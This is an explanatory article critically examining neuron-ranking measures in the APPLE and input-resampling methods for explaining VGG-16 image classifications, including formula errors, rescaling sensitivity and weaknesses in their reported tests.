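# Baseline choice in information-flow explanations of image classifiers

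## What is an information-flow explanation, and what does "baseline" mean in it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "polar bear" or "tennis ball". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are learned from labelled pictures. An explanation of a classifier is meant to help a person understand why a particular picture received its answer. Many explanations mark the pixels that affected the answer. An information-flow explanation instead identifies the network's internal units, or neurons, that carried information from the picture to the answer.

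Two methods from Carnegie Mellon University are early examples. *Vision-Based Navigation and Deep-Learning Explanation for Autonomy* (Konam, 2017), a master's thesis in robotics, introduced APPLE (Automatic Patch Pattern Labeling for Explanation) so that if a drone stopped in mid-air, its user could find out whether it had stopped for a person or for something else in the scene. *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (Konam, Quah and colleagues, 2017) extended the tests from 10 pictures of polar bears to 360 pictures of polar bears, dogs and people. *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* (Lengerich, Konam and colleagues, 2017) kept most of APPLE's procedure but measured each neuron on many slightly altered copies of the picture.

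### From pixels to a class score

All three works used VGG-16, a network Simonyan and Zisserman designed for a contest with 1,000 classes and described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel. Thirteen convolutional layers process the image in turn, and three dense layers then produce the class scores.

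A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. In VGG-16, each filter covers 3 by 3 positions and has one number, called a weight, for each position in each input channel. The first layer's input has three colour channels, so each of its filters has 27 weights. At each place, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large number where the picture changes from bright to dark from left to right, and a number near zero on a plain wall.

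The result then passes through the ReLU function, max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output is called an activation. Applying one filter at every position produces a grid of activations called a feature map or channel. All positions in the map share the same weights, so they respond to the same kind of pattern, as *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) points out.

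So there are two ways to count neurons. The first layer of VGG-16 has about 3.2 million if each position is a neuron, or 64 if each channel is. Konam's thesis and the resampling paper describe a neuron that outputs a whole matrix, which is closer to a channel. Konam, Quah and colleagues give each neuron a row and a column, and score it together with a small window of neighbours.

Max pooling follows the 2nd, 4th, 7th, 10th and 13th convolutional layers. It keeps only the largest activation in each 2-by-2 square, which halves the width and height of every map. The number of channels grows from 64 to 512 through the network, so after the last pooling step the image is represented by 512 maps of 7 by 7, or 25,088 numbers. Each unit in the dense layers then takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The last dense layer has 1,000 units, one per class, and a softmax function turns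 their scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with each image. An importance measure, a formula that scores neurons to rank them, can use either.

The table shows the layout of the convolutional layers. The last column lists the receptive field Yu and colleagues calculated for each layer, which is the width of the square of input pixels that can affect one position in that layer.

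| Convolutional layers | Size of each map | Channels | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 224 × 224 | 64 | 3, 5 |
| 3–4 | 112 × 112 | 128 | 10, 14 |
| 5–7 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 24, 32, 40 |
| 8–10 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 60, 76, 92 |
| 11–13 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 132, 164, 196 |

### Scoring, selecting and tracing

APPLE and input resampling share three steps. First, both run the picture through the network and score the importance of every neuron in the chosen layers. APPLE offers four scoring formulas, built from sums and variances of activations or weights, and the resampling paper adds two that need the batch of altered copies. Second, both rank the neurons within each layer and keep the top five, which in layer 7 is five out of 256 if a neuron is a channel. Third, both trace each of the five back to a patch of the input picture.

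In one of Konam's examples, the picture shows a polar bear. Five neurons in each of seven layers give 35 patches, which APPLE passes to a small secondary classifier. This classifier was trained on hand-cropped pieces of polar bears and labels each patch as eye, ear, nose, fur, paw or none of these. The patches with the most confident labels were all labeled "nose". The explanation given to a user would be that the network classified the picture as a polar bear and that the neurons with the highest scores were responding to its nose.

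For the tracing, both methods borrow the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. A deconvnet runs the layers of a trained network in reverse. It begins with the activation of interest and sets all the other activations in that layer to zero. It then works downwards by repeating three operations until it reaches the pixels:

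- Unpooling. Max pooling discards three values out of four, so nothing can undo it exactly. During the forward pass the method therefore records where each maximum sat, in what Zeiler and Fergus call switches. If a square held 1 and 4 in its top row and 0 and 2 below, the network passed on the 4 and the switch reads "top right". On the way back the reconstructed value goes to the top right and the other three places get zero.
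- Rectifying. The reconstruction passes through ReLU, because the activations it is meant to reconstruct were never negative.
- Filtering. The method applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. In effect each surviving value paints a copy of its filter, scaled by that value, onto the layer beneath.

A trace from a single position in layer 7 ends in a square 40 pixels wide. The resampling paper does not specify how it gets one such square from a neuron's whole matrix of activations. Presumably the trace starts from a single position with a strong activation, since tracing from the whole matrix would highlight large parts of the picture.

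Zeiler and Fergus checked their traces by sliding a grey square over the picture. A feature map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that the trace had shown, so the trace does find what the neuron responded to. But it doesn't show whether the class score depended on that neuron. In the same experiment, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer of their network responded to text on the bodywork of a car, while the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the score depended on a dog.

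Later papers gave reasons to trust the traced image less. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that the deconvnet computes almost the same thing as the gradient of the activation, i.e. how much the activation would change if each pixel changed a little. The two differ only in how they treat ReLU. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that the method failed to give sharp pictures for the higher layers of a network without max pooling, which has no switches. According to *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), a deconvnet with max pooling does little more than imperfectly recover the input image. A recognisable nose in a trace is therefore weak evidence that "noseness" drove the answer. This matters less for APPLE and resampling because they mainly need the location of the patch, which the network's geometry determines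 once a neuron and a position are chosen. But it also means that the explanation depends almost entirely on the ranking.

### Why only the middle layers

Konam's thesis and the resampling paper examined layers 3 to 9, and Konam, Quah and colleagues examined only layers 5 to 7. They gave similar reasons for leaving out the first and last layers. Patches from the first two layers are too small to train a patch classifier on, and earlier research had shown that first layers learn simple strokes and edges. Patches from the last layers are large enough to contain several body parts, so no single label fits them.

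Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive a formula for these sizes in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The size is 1 plus a contribution from each layer, which is the filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides (step sizes) of all the layers below that layer. For layer 5 of VGG-16, the first two convolutions add 2 each and the first pooling adds 1. The next two convolutions add 4 each, since positions are now two pixels apart, and the second pooling adds 2. Layer 5 adds 8, for a total of 24 pixels. Araujo and colleagues also note that pixels near the centre of the square influence the neuron more than those at the edge, so drawing the patch as a full square somewhat overstates the neuron's reach.

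These numbers support the lower cut-off better than the upper one. A layer-10 patch is 92 pixels wide and covers about 17% of the area of a 224-pixel picture, well short of the "majority of the image" that the thesis and the resampling paper give as the reason for exclusion. By that criterion, the cut-off would fall at layer 12. Konam's person detector was trained on pictures of only 68 by 128 pixels, so a layer-10 patch can span the full width and cover about 72% of the area. But a layer-9 patch, which Konam kept, can also cover a majority, at 59%. The boundary looks like a judgement about which patches were useful to label. This matters because a larger patch is more likely to touch the object by chance, and the rankings from both methods are judged partly by the share of patches that touch the object.

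### The contrast with a pixel heatmap

A heatmap colours each pixel by its importance to the classifier's answer. Konam, Quah and colleagues compare APPLE with two heatmap methods, Class Activation Mapping (CAM) and LIME, and object that neither shows how the network used the features it found. CAM highlights the most discriminative regions but requires a particular network design. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction and marks the image segments that favour the class. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) makes a similar criticism, saying that heatmap methods often work well for showing where the evidence lies but give little insight into how internal representations interact across layers.

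The patches add little information about which areas of an image influence the classification. Konam compared them with CAM heatmaps by eye and judged that the patches from layers 3 to 7 covered roughly the same areas. But each patch is also linked to a specific layer and neuron, which an engineer could in principle inspect or switch off.

However, the term "information flow" suggests more than this procedure shows. Current research on the inner workings of networks describes a mechanism as a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as a part of the network's computation made of nodes and edges, where the edges represent information flow between the nodes. APPLE and resampling select only nodes. They rank each layer separately, and their output doesn't link a chosen neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 6. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) makes the same criticism of neuron-based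 work on vision models in general, saying that it shows which information a network encodes but not how the network routes it.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Lengerich and colleagues call APPLE's four formulas "baseline metrics". Here "baseline" has its usual scientific meaning of an older or simpler method that a new one has to beat, and "comparison measure" is a clearer name. Suppose a new measure selects 35 patches and 33 of them contain part of a person. If ranking the neurons by plain activation sum gives 32 such patches, the new measure has gained only one.

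In other work on explanations, a baseline is a reference state, or the value that represents "no information here". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines baselines for integrated gradients, a heatmap method that scores a pixel by following the network's output as the picture changes gradually from a reference image into the real one. The score contains the factor x − x′, the pixel's value minus its value in the reference image. With an all-black reference, every black pixel therefore scores zero, even when it is part of the object, as in a picture of a killer whale. Simonyan and Zisserman subtract the average training colour from every pixel, so in VGG-16 an input of zeros is a uniform picture in that colour rather than black.

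The same problem arises with neurons. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 5.0 on one picture and averages 4.8 over many pictures, while neuron B has an activation of 2.0 and averages 0.1. A ranks higher if activations are measured from zero, but B ranks higher if they are measured from each neuron's average, because B is 1.9 above its average and A is only 0.2 above. A comparison measure can therefore have an implicit reference state. For example, ranking neurons by the sum of their activations measures each one from zero.

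The tracing step also has a reference state, because the deconvnet sets all the other activations in the layer to zero. Zero is a natural choice for any single neuron, since ReLU produces it constantly, and Yu and colleagues found that the share of zeros in VGG-16 generally rises towards the higher layers. A layer with only one active neuron is much less natural, but this does limited damage because the network never computes a class score from the emptied layer and the switches come from the intact image. Holding the other neurons at their averages would change the result considerably, because each would add its own filters to the trace. Changing the reference for the traced neuron has less effect. Every operation on the way down scales in proportion to its input, so tracing a single position of neuron A from 0.2 instead of 5.0 gives the same picture, 25 times fainter.

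## How can one image's activations and the network's weights rank neurons?

Konam's thesis begins with the point that the signal a neuron passes on depends on how strongly it responds to the image and how heavily the next layer weights that response. A neuron with a modest output may still contribute a lot to later neurons if the next layer multiplies it by large weights. APPLE scores the response and the weights separately, using a sum and a variance for each, which gives four measures.

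Engineers already used similar statistics for pruning, removing the least useful parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) list the mean and standard deviation of a feature map as reasonable criteria, along with the average squared weight of the filter that produces the map. They argue that filters act as detectors because ReLU leaves many activations at zero, and that a detector with a small output is probably unimportant for the task. Pruning scores draw on many training examples because they have to hold for every picture the network will process, whereas APPLE uses one picture because it has to explain only the network's answer for that picture.

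### The four measures

A neuron's activation map contains N numbers, written a, and the next layer applies M weights, written w, to that map. The measures are as follows.

| Measure | Formula | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sum | Σa | A strong response, or a weaker one over a large area |
| Activation variance | Σa²/N − (Σa/N)² | A response much stronger in some places than in others |
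| Weight sum | Σw | An output that the next layer mostly adds, not subtracts |
| Weight variance | Σw²/M − (Σw/M)² | An output to which the next layer applies very unequal weights |

The sum and the variance of a map's activations can rank neurons differently. A map with four positions and the values (1, 2, 3, 2) has a larger sum than one with the values (0, 0, 0, 7), 8 against 7, but a much smaller variance, 0.5 against about 9.2. Fur covers most of a polar bear and would tend to produce a map like the first, while a nose would tend to produce one like the second.

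Konam expected a high variance to mark neurons that detect changes in intensity, such as the edges of objects. This doesn't follow for activations, because a neuron that responds to plain bright areas also has a high variance if half of the picture is sky. The idea works better for weights. A 3-by-3 block of weights with 1s on the left, 0s in the middle and −1s on the right has a high variance and finds vertical edges. However, it finds them in the neuron's map, so the neuron that detects them is in the next layer.

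The same block of weights sums to zero because its positive and negative weights cancel. This is a weakness of the weight sum, since a neuron can score zero even when its outgoing weights are large. A neuron with large negative outgoing weights ranks last, although it may affect the answer a great deal. Molchanov and colleagues avoid this by squaring the weights. They also use incoming weights, whereas APPLE uses outgoing ones.

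It is also unclear which weights belong in the sum. A channel in layer 5 of VGG-16 feeds all 256 filters of layer 6, and each filter applies its own 3-by-3 block of weights to it, so the channel has 2,304 outgoing weights. Konam's formula has one "weight matrix" per neuron and leaves out the receiving neuron. The formula in the later APPLE paper by Konam and colleagues includes an index for the receiving neuron but doesn't sum over it. Anyone reproducing the measure would have to guess whether to use one block or all 256.

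The later paper uses single positions instead of whole channels, which adds another problem. If the window around each position is 3 by 3, two neighbouring neurons share six of their nine values, so the five highest activation sums in a layer can come from almost the same spot.

The switch causes more trouble for the weight measures. The positions in a channel share their weights, so all 3,136 positions of a layer-5 map get the same weight sum. If one of them is in the top five, the other 3,135 are tied with it, and breaking the tie requires a criterion other than the weights.

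Because the weights are fixed, the two weight rankings alone would give a photograph of a polar bear and one of a dog the same top five channels in each layer. Konam saw this problem and added a rule, or gate, that removes inactive neurons from both rankings. The image affects the choice of channels only through this gate, so the two photographs would still get the same top five unless one of those channels was inactive on one of them.

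### Checking the printed formulas

The thesis and the APPLE paper say "variance" without giving a formula. Lengerich and colleagues give the formula as Σa² − (Σa)², the sum of the squares minus the square of the sum, with no division by the number of values.

Without the division, the result isn't a variance. For the map (1, 2, 3, 2), the squares add up to 18 and the square of the sum is 64. The true variance is 18/4 − (8/4)² = 0.5, and the printed formula gives 18 − 64 = −46. For the map (0, 0, 0, 1), the true variance is 1/4 − (1/4)² = 0.1875, and the printed formula gives 1 − 1 = 0. The first map has the higher variance but gets the lower score, so the printed formula reverses the order of the two neurons.

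This applies beyond the two examples. When no activation is negative, the printed score can't be positive, because the square of the sum includes all the squares plus the products of every pair of values. The score is zero only if at most one position in the map is active. A neuron that doesn't respond to the picture would therefore score zero and tie for first place.

On a map of realistic size, the square of the sum dominates the score. For a layer-5 map whose 3,136 values have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the squares add up to 6,272, while the square of the sum is about 9.8 million. Doubling the variance would change the printed score by 0.03%. Ranking by this formula would therefore almost exactly reverse the ranking by activation sum.

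Lengerich and colleagues print the same expression for the weights. It causes less error there when positive and negative weights roughly cancel, because the square of their sum is then small.

The error in the printed formula seems more likely to come from typesetting than from the experiment. Lengerich and colleagues published their code, which may well differ from the formula, since most numerical software has a built-in variance function that divides correctly. They also report that 91% of the patches chosen by activation variance contained part of a person, which would be surprising if the formula they used ranked silent neurons highly. Still, anyone who implements the measure from the paper will get the wrong ranking.

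The gate has a similar problem. In the APPLE paper, it multiplies the weights by 1 if the neuron's activation is at least 0 and by 0 otherwise. But the paper defines the activation as the value after ReLU, which is never below 0, so the gate always multiplies by 1 and has no effect.

Requiring activations to be greater than 0, rather than at least 0, would exclude many of them. *Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016) ran VGG-16 on 50,000 images and counted the zeros after ReLU. On average, 48% of the activations in layer 5 were zero, 49% in layer 6 and 70% in layer 7, the three layers the APPLE paper examines.

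Konam's thesis applies the condition "greater than 0" to the value before ReLU, which can be negative, so this version does exclude neurons. The thesis also describes discarding them as a step the program carried out. However, the value is a whole matrix, and Konam doesn't specify whether one positive entry is enough to keep the neuron.

If the activation measures in the thesis also use values from before ReLU, as its notation implies, the rankings can change again. A map of (−3, −3, 5, 2) sums to 1 before ReLU and 7 after it. A flat map of (1, 1, 1, 1) sums to 4 either way, so it ranks higher than the first map before ReLU and lower after it. Unlike the thesis, *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) states explicitly that its activation statistics come from before ReLU.

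### The same function, a different ranking

Correct formulas would still leave a difficulty, which is that all four scores depend on something that has no effect on the network's answers.

ReLU keeps positive numbers as they are and sets negative ones to zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. If we multiply one channel's incoming weights and its added constant (the bias) by c, every activation in its map becomes c times as large. If we then divide by c every weight that the next layer applies to that map, the two changes cancel and the next layer's weighted sums stay the same. This still holds with max pooling between the layers, because multiplying all four numbers it compares by c also multiplies the largest by c.

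*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states this rule for all hidden units at once, each with its own factor. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) treats it in a general setting that includes pooling layers and VGG-type networks.

Rescaling a neuron by c changes its APPLE scores. The activation sum grows by a factor of c and the activation variance by c², while the weight sum shrinks by a factor of c and the weight variance by c². Suppose neuron A has an activation sum of 8 and a weight sum of 2, and neuron B has an activation sum of 6 and a weight sum of 3. A ranks first by activation sum and B ranks first by weight sum. Rescaling B with c = 2 changes its activation sum to 12 and its weight sum to 1.5. This reverses both rankings, even though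 the network still classifies every image the same way.

The rescaling changes which neurons APPLE chooses, and this choice is supposed to explain how the network reached its answer. Most of the other steps are unaffected. The gate depends only on whether a value is positive, which multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change. The strongest position in a map stays the strongest, and the deconvnet trace keeps its shape and changes only in brightness.

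APPLE compares neurons only within a layer, but this gives no protection because c can differ between neurons in the same layer. To compare layers, Molchanov and colleagues recommend dividing all the scores in a layer by the same number, which gives no protection either.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, measured how much rescaling units can change such a ranking. In one test, Asiaee took a small image classifier with 256 units in its second-to-last layer, selected the half with the highest activation variance, rescaled each unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and selected again. The original and rescaled networks' class scores differed by less than 0.00001. The overlap between the two selections, counted as the units in both divided by the units in either, averaged 0.346. This is close to the one third expected from two random halves, which would share 64 units out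 of 192. With milder factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap was 0.371. Asiaee computed variance across many pictures rather than across the positions in one map, but rescaling a unit by c multiplies both kinds of variance by c².

However, nobody rescales a network before explaining it, and training doesn't set the scales at random. Simonyan and Zisserman trained VGG-16 with a penalty on squared weights, as many others do. This penalty pulls each neuron towards the scale at which its incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares, because that scale makes their total smallest. The size of the weights in a network trained this way may well carry some information about which neurons matter.

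An experiment by Gonon and colleagues partly supports the reply. They trained a ResNet-18, removed the smallest 80% of its weights and retrained the rest, which gave an accuracy of 66.5%. Choosing the weights to remove by a measure that rescaling cannot affect gave 66.0%. But when they first multiplied channels by factors of 1, 128 or 4,096 and compensated in the next layer, removing the smallest weights gave only 15.8%, while the other measure still gave 66.0%. When they removed only 10% or 20% of the weights, the rescaling barely reduced accuracy.

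So weight size was a usable guide in the trained network, but it failed after a change that didn't affect the function. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), rescaling the weights can change the path of ordinary gradient descent even when the function stays the same. The original scale therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, and so do APPLE's scores. Asiaee makes it a basic requirement that networks computing the same function get the same selection of units, and none of the four measures meets it.

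Ranking neurons by the product of the two sums would be a simple fix, because rescaling multiplies the activation sum by c and divides the weight sum by c, which leaves the product unchanged. In the example above, the product is 16 for neuron A and 18 for neuron B, both before and after rescaling.

Where no pooling step comes between two layers, the product is also the total amount that a neuron adds to the next layer before ReLU. This is because the sum of a convolution's outputs equals the sum of its input times the sum of its weights, apart from small losses at the borders. Konam set out to measure something close to this total. Asiaee uses a related score, the activation variance times the sum of the squared outgoing weights. In the rescaling test, that score selected the same units every time.

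Even when neurons are ranked by this product, positive and negative contributions can cancel, and a large contribution to the next layer may not affect the final class score.

### What the tests found

For the first tests, Konam collected only 10 pictures of polar bears from the internet, chosen to vary in pose, lighting and background, and took 35 patches per picture for each measure. Polar bears are a hard case because they often resemble the snow behind them. Konam compared every patch with its picture by hand and counted it as correct if it contained any part of the bear. Patch localisation is the share of patches that were correct. Konam and colleagues repeated the test on 360 pictures with 15 patches each and added a control that picked neurons at random.

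Both works also report label precision, the share of patches where the secondary classifier's first choice of label (such as "nose" or "fur") matched a label assigned by hand. Top-2 precision counts a patch as correct if either of the classifier's first two choices matched.

| Measure | Localisation, Konam | Top-1 label, Konam | Localisation, Konam and colleagues | Top-1 label, Konam and colleagues | Top-2 label, Konam and colleagues |
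|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sum | 0.94 | 0.571 | 0.91 | 0.610 | 0.810 |
| Weight variance | 0.91 | 0.551 | 0.92 | 0.632 | 0.784 |
| Activation sum | 0.92 | 0.626 | 0.93 | 0.697 | 0.832 |
| Activation variance | 0.91 | 0.608 | 0.91 | 0.641 | 0.871 |
| Random neurons | not tested | not tested | 0.54 | 0.614 | 0.782 |

The localisation figures don't show that any measure is better than the others. In the thesis, the best and worst measures differ by about 10 patches out of 350, and patches from the same picture are hardly independent. The order of the measures also changed between tests, with the weight sum first in the thesis and joint last in the larger test.

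Lengerich and colleagues report exactly the same localisation figures as the thesis for the four measures: 0.94, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.91. But their test used 5 pictures of people and a differently trained network. Four identical figures from such different tests would be quite a coincidence, and Lengerich and colleagues don't comment on it. Counting the two sets as independent confirmation would be unwise.

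In the control, randomly chosen neurons led to the object 54% of the time, compared with more than 90% for neurons chosen by the four measures. This large gap may have little to do with choosing the right neurons.

In the APPLE paper a neuron is a position, so a random neuron presumably sits at a random place in the picture. By Hu and colleagues' count, it would also be inactive about half the time or more. A measure could therefore beat this control just by selecting places where the network responds strongly, whatever the channel. The weight sum's score of 0.91 also suggests this, because the weights contain no information about place. They leave the positions within a channel tied, and if the program had taken the first five, the patches would have crowded into one corner of the picture and mostly missed the object. Most likely the activations determined where each patch went, even when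 the weights determined the channel.

A better control would be to pick a channel at random and trace it from its strongest position. If that also scored about 0.9, the importance measures would have added nothing to localisation. Konam and colleagues don't report such a test.

Random neurons did about as well as those chosen by weight sum on the labels, which are what the user would read. Their top-1 precision was 0.614, compared with 0.610 for the weight sum. The activation sum was clearly better at 0.697, but about three in ten of its labels were still wrong. Konam and colleagues find the random result unsurprising because a random patch often shows only background, for which the classifier's "none" label is correct.

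That explanation requires a classifier that recognises background, but Konam reports that the one in the thesis labelled fewer than 10% of the background patches correctly. At that rate, random neurons could not have reached 0.614. If the classifier had correctly labelled all of the 54% of patches that touched the object and 10% of the other 46%, the total would still be only 0.586. Something must have changed between the two experiments, but the later paper doesn't identify it, and both works report about 80 training pictures per label for the animal classifier and 80% accuracy in its own test. Since random neurons can match the score, it mostly measures the classifier.

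In both works, the two activation measures have higher label precision than the two weight measures, although the gap between activation variance and weight variance in the larger test is under one point. An advantage for activations would make sense because, unlike the weights, they depend on the image.

### Would any of the four do?

Konam concluded from the similar localisation scores that any of the four measures could be used to extract important neurons, and Konam and colleagues concluded the same from the larger test. But the scores could be similar for at least two other reasons. The measures might choose different neurons whose patches happen to fall on the same conspicuous parts of the image. Or the test might be too easy to distinguish the measures, since a patch passes if it touches any part of the object.

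Neither work reports how far the four lists of chosen neurons overlap, which would have helped to settle the matter. Research on pruning suggests that the overlap could be small. *Convolution-Weight-Distribution Assumption* (2020) compared how several types of criteria, including ones based on weight size and on activations, rank the filters of VGG-16. In the layers it examined, most of the different types produced rankings that were not very similar. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* also got different results from removing filters by weight size and by most activation statistics. These studies used many pictures and somewhat different formulas, so they can't show what happened in APPLE, but they make it doubtful that four such different measures all picked the same neurons.

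This hardly matters for drawing boxes around a polar bear, where the paper's reading is reasonable, but it matters a lot for an information-flow explanation. An engineer who wanted to know why a drone had stopped might examine five channels under the activation sum and five quite different ones under the weight sum. Both lists could score above 0.9 for localisation, and the score would not show which channels the network had relied on.

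For future work, Konam and colleagues suggested the more demanding test of blocking out the important patches and checking whether their measured importance matches the change in the class score. This would show whether the network relies on those patches, but not whether it relies on the ranked neurons, because many other neurons respond to the same pixels.

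## How are similar inputs sampled, and what do they add?

APPLE's scores come from one run of the network on one picture. If two channels in a layer have activation sums of 8.0 and 7.9, a little camera noise could swap their order, and the user might then see a different patch. Lengerich and colleagues argue more generally that a powerful network easily overfits its training data, so a measure taken from a single picture can be sensitive to noise. They instead look for neurons that stay important across a neighbourhood of similar pictures.

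However, they don't report how unstable APPLE's rankings are. A simple check would have been to rank the neurons on each of many noisy copies and count how often the same five ranked highest. The objection also applies mainly to the two activation measures. The two weight measures use the picture only to exclude inactive neurons, so noise can hardly change them.

### From LIME to 50 noisy copies

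The idea of sampling around a picture comes from LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME divides a picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many versions of the picture with randomly chosen superpixels greyed out. It records the classifier's probability for the class on each version. It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per superpixel, giving more weight to versions closer to the original and allowing only a few nonzero coefficients. A superpixel with a large positive coefficient is evidence for the class.

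Lengerich and colleagues have two objections to the linear model. Little theory guarantees that a deep network behaves almost linearly near a given picture, and a model of the input doesn't tell an engineer how to improve the network. They therefore keep LIME's sampling, drop its linear model and score the network's own neurons:

1. Make 50 copies of the picture, multiplying every pixel value by its own random factor, 1 + N(0, 0.1).
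2. Run all 50 copies through the network and record every neuron's activation on each.
3. Score each neuron in layers 3 to 9 with one of two new measures.
4. Keep the top five neurons in each layer and trace them back to patches with the deconvnet, as in APPLE.

N(0, 0.1) stands for a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. Lengerich and colleagues don't specify whether 0.1 is the standard deviation or the variance. If it is the standard deviation, about two thirds of the factors lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so a pixel with a value of 200 usually ends up between 180 and 220. If it is the variance, as in textbook notation, the standard deviation is about 0.32 and the noise is about three times as strong.

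All 50 noisy copies show the same face in the same place, whereas LIME removes parts of the picture, so some of its versions show what the classifier does when the face is missing. The noisy copies can show whether a neuron stays steady or moves with the class score, but not what happens without the feature it detects.

Unlike LIME, the procedure also doesn't weight the noisy copies by their closeness to the original. This probably makes no difference, because independent noise on thousands of pixels leaves all the copies at almost the same distance from it.

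A more serious omission is that Lengerich and colleagues do not average APPLE's activation sum over the 50 copies. This would be the simplest use of the copies, and it would reduce the effect of noise without a new formula. They compare old measures computed on one picture with new measures computed on many copies, so a difference in results could come from the sampling or from the formulas.

### Correlation with the output

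The first new measure is the size of the correlation between a neuron's activation and the network's output. With zᵢ for the activation on copy i, oᵢ for the output on that copy and n for the number of copies, the formula is

|nΣzᵢoᵢ − ΣzᵢΣoᵢ| / √([nΣzᵢ² − (Σzᵢ)²] × [nΣoᵢ² − (Σoᵢ)²])

The result lies between 0 and 1. Here is an invented example with four copies.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Importance |
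|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "person" | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 | |
| Neuron A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 10 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Neuron C | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |

Neuron A rises and falls exactly with the score. Neuron B does the opposite, but the formula takes the absolute value, so B gets the same importance as A. This avoids a weakness of APPLE's weight sum, which ranks a neuron with large negative weights last. But a user who sees the patches for A and B can't tell which one went with a higher score for "person".

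The formula treats a neuron's activation as one number per copy, but Lengerich and colleagues define a neuron's output as a matrix. Anyone reproducing the measure has to decide how to reduce the matrix to a number. Summing its entries could give quite different correlations from taking the largest one.

Unlike APPLE's four measures, correlation does not change under the rescaling described in the previous section. Multiplying every activation of neuron A by c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the correlation by c, so the result is the same. Two networks that differ only in the scale of their neurons therefore get the same ranking.

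With only 50 copies, chance can also produce sizeable correlations. If a layer had 256 channels with no real relationship to the output, a standard calculation suggests that the top five would still show correlations of about 0.33 or more. Many true correlations are probably larger, because real neurons receive the same noisy pixels as the output, but Lengerich and colleagues report no values. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that sampling around an input can make LIME's explanations statistically uncertain, and resampling has the same source of error.

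### Activation precision

The second measure favours steady neurons. All 50 copies come from one picture and have the same correct label, so a perfect network would give the same output for all of them. Lengerich and colleagues infer that a neuron whose activation varies little across the copies has probably learned a feature that generalises. They first discard neurons whose activation is below a threshold, λ. For each remaining neuron they take the variance across the copies at every position in its map, and average the reciprocals:

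(1/RC) Σ 1/Var(z[r][c])

R and C are the numbers of rows and columns in the map, and the sum runs over all positions. The published formula again omits the divisions required to compute a variance. As written, it would rank the strongest neurons first rather than the steadiest.

Even the correct formula has a problem with scale. Suppose neuron A averages 1 across the copies and neuron B averages 10, and both vary by 10%. A has a standard deviation of 0.1, a variance of 0.01 and a precision of 100, while all three are 1 for B. The two neurons are equally steady relative to their averages, but A scores 100 times higher. To match A's score, B would have to vary by only 1%.

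A neuron that averages 0.1 and varies by 10% has an even higher precision of 10,000. In general, a neuron with an average of m and a variation of 10% has a precision of 100/m². If all the neurons in a layer varied by the same percentage, the top five would be the five weakest that passed the threshold. The neuron averaging 0.1 would rank first with λ at 0.05, A with λ at 0.5, and B with λ at 2.

So the threshold may determine much of the ranking, but Lengerich and colleagues don't report its value or whether they used the same one for all seven layers. A single threshold would probably remove very different shares of the neurons in different layers, since the typical size of an activation can change from layer to layer.

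Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) also needed a threshold to separate active neurons from inactive ones in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, a study of whether neurons keep their activity when a picture is blurred, rotated or made noisy. They tested the threshold by requiring that switching off all the inactive neurons for a picture leave the network's performance intact, and that switching off all the active ones reduce it to guessing. The same test would have justified the choice of λ.

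Rescaling can change the precision ranking. If we multiply B's incoming weights and bias by 0.05 and its outgoing weights by 20, the network's outputs stay the same. But B now averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its precision rises from 1 to 400. B overtakes A if λ is below 0.5 and drops out if λ is above 0.5.

Zaidi and colleagues note the same freedom to rescale, and remove its effect by dividing each neuron's activity by its highest value on any picture. Another option is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0.1 for both A and B. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) reject it in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* because many networks are designed to have activations that average zero. This is less of a problem after ReLU, when every active neuron has a positive average.

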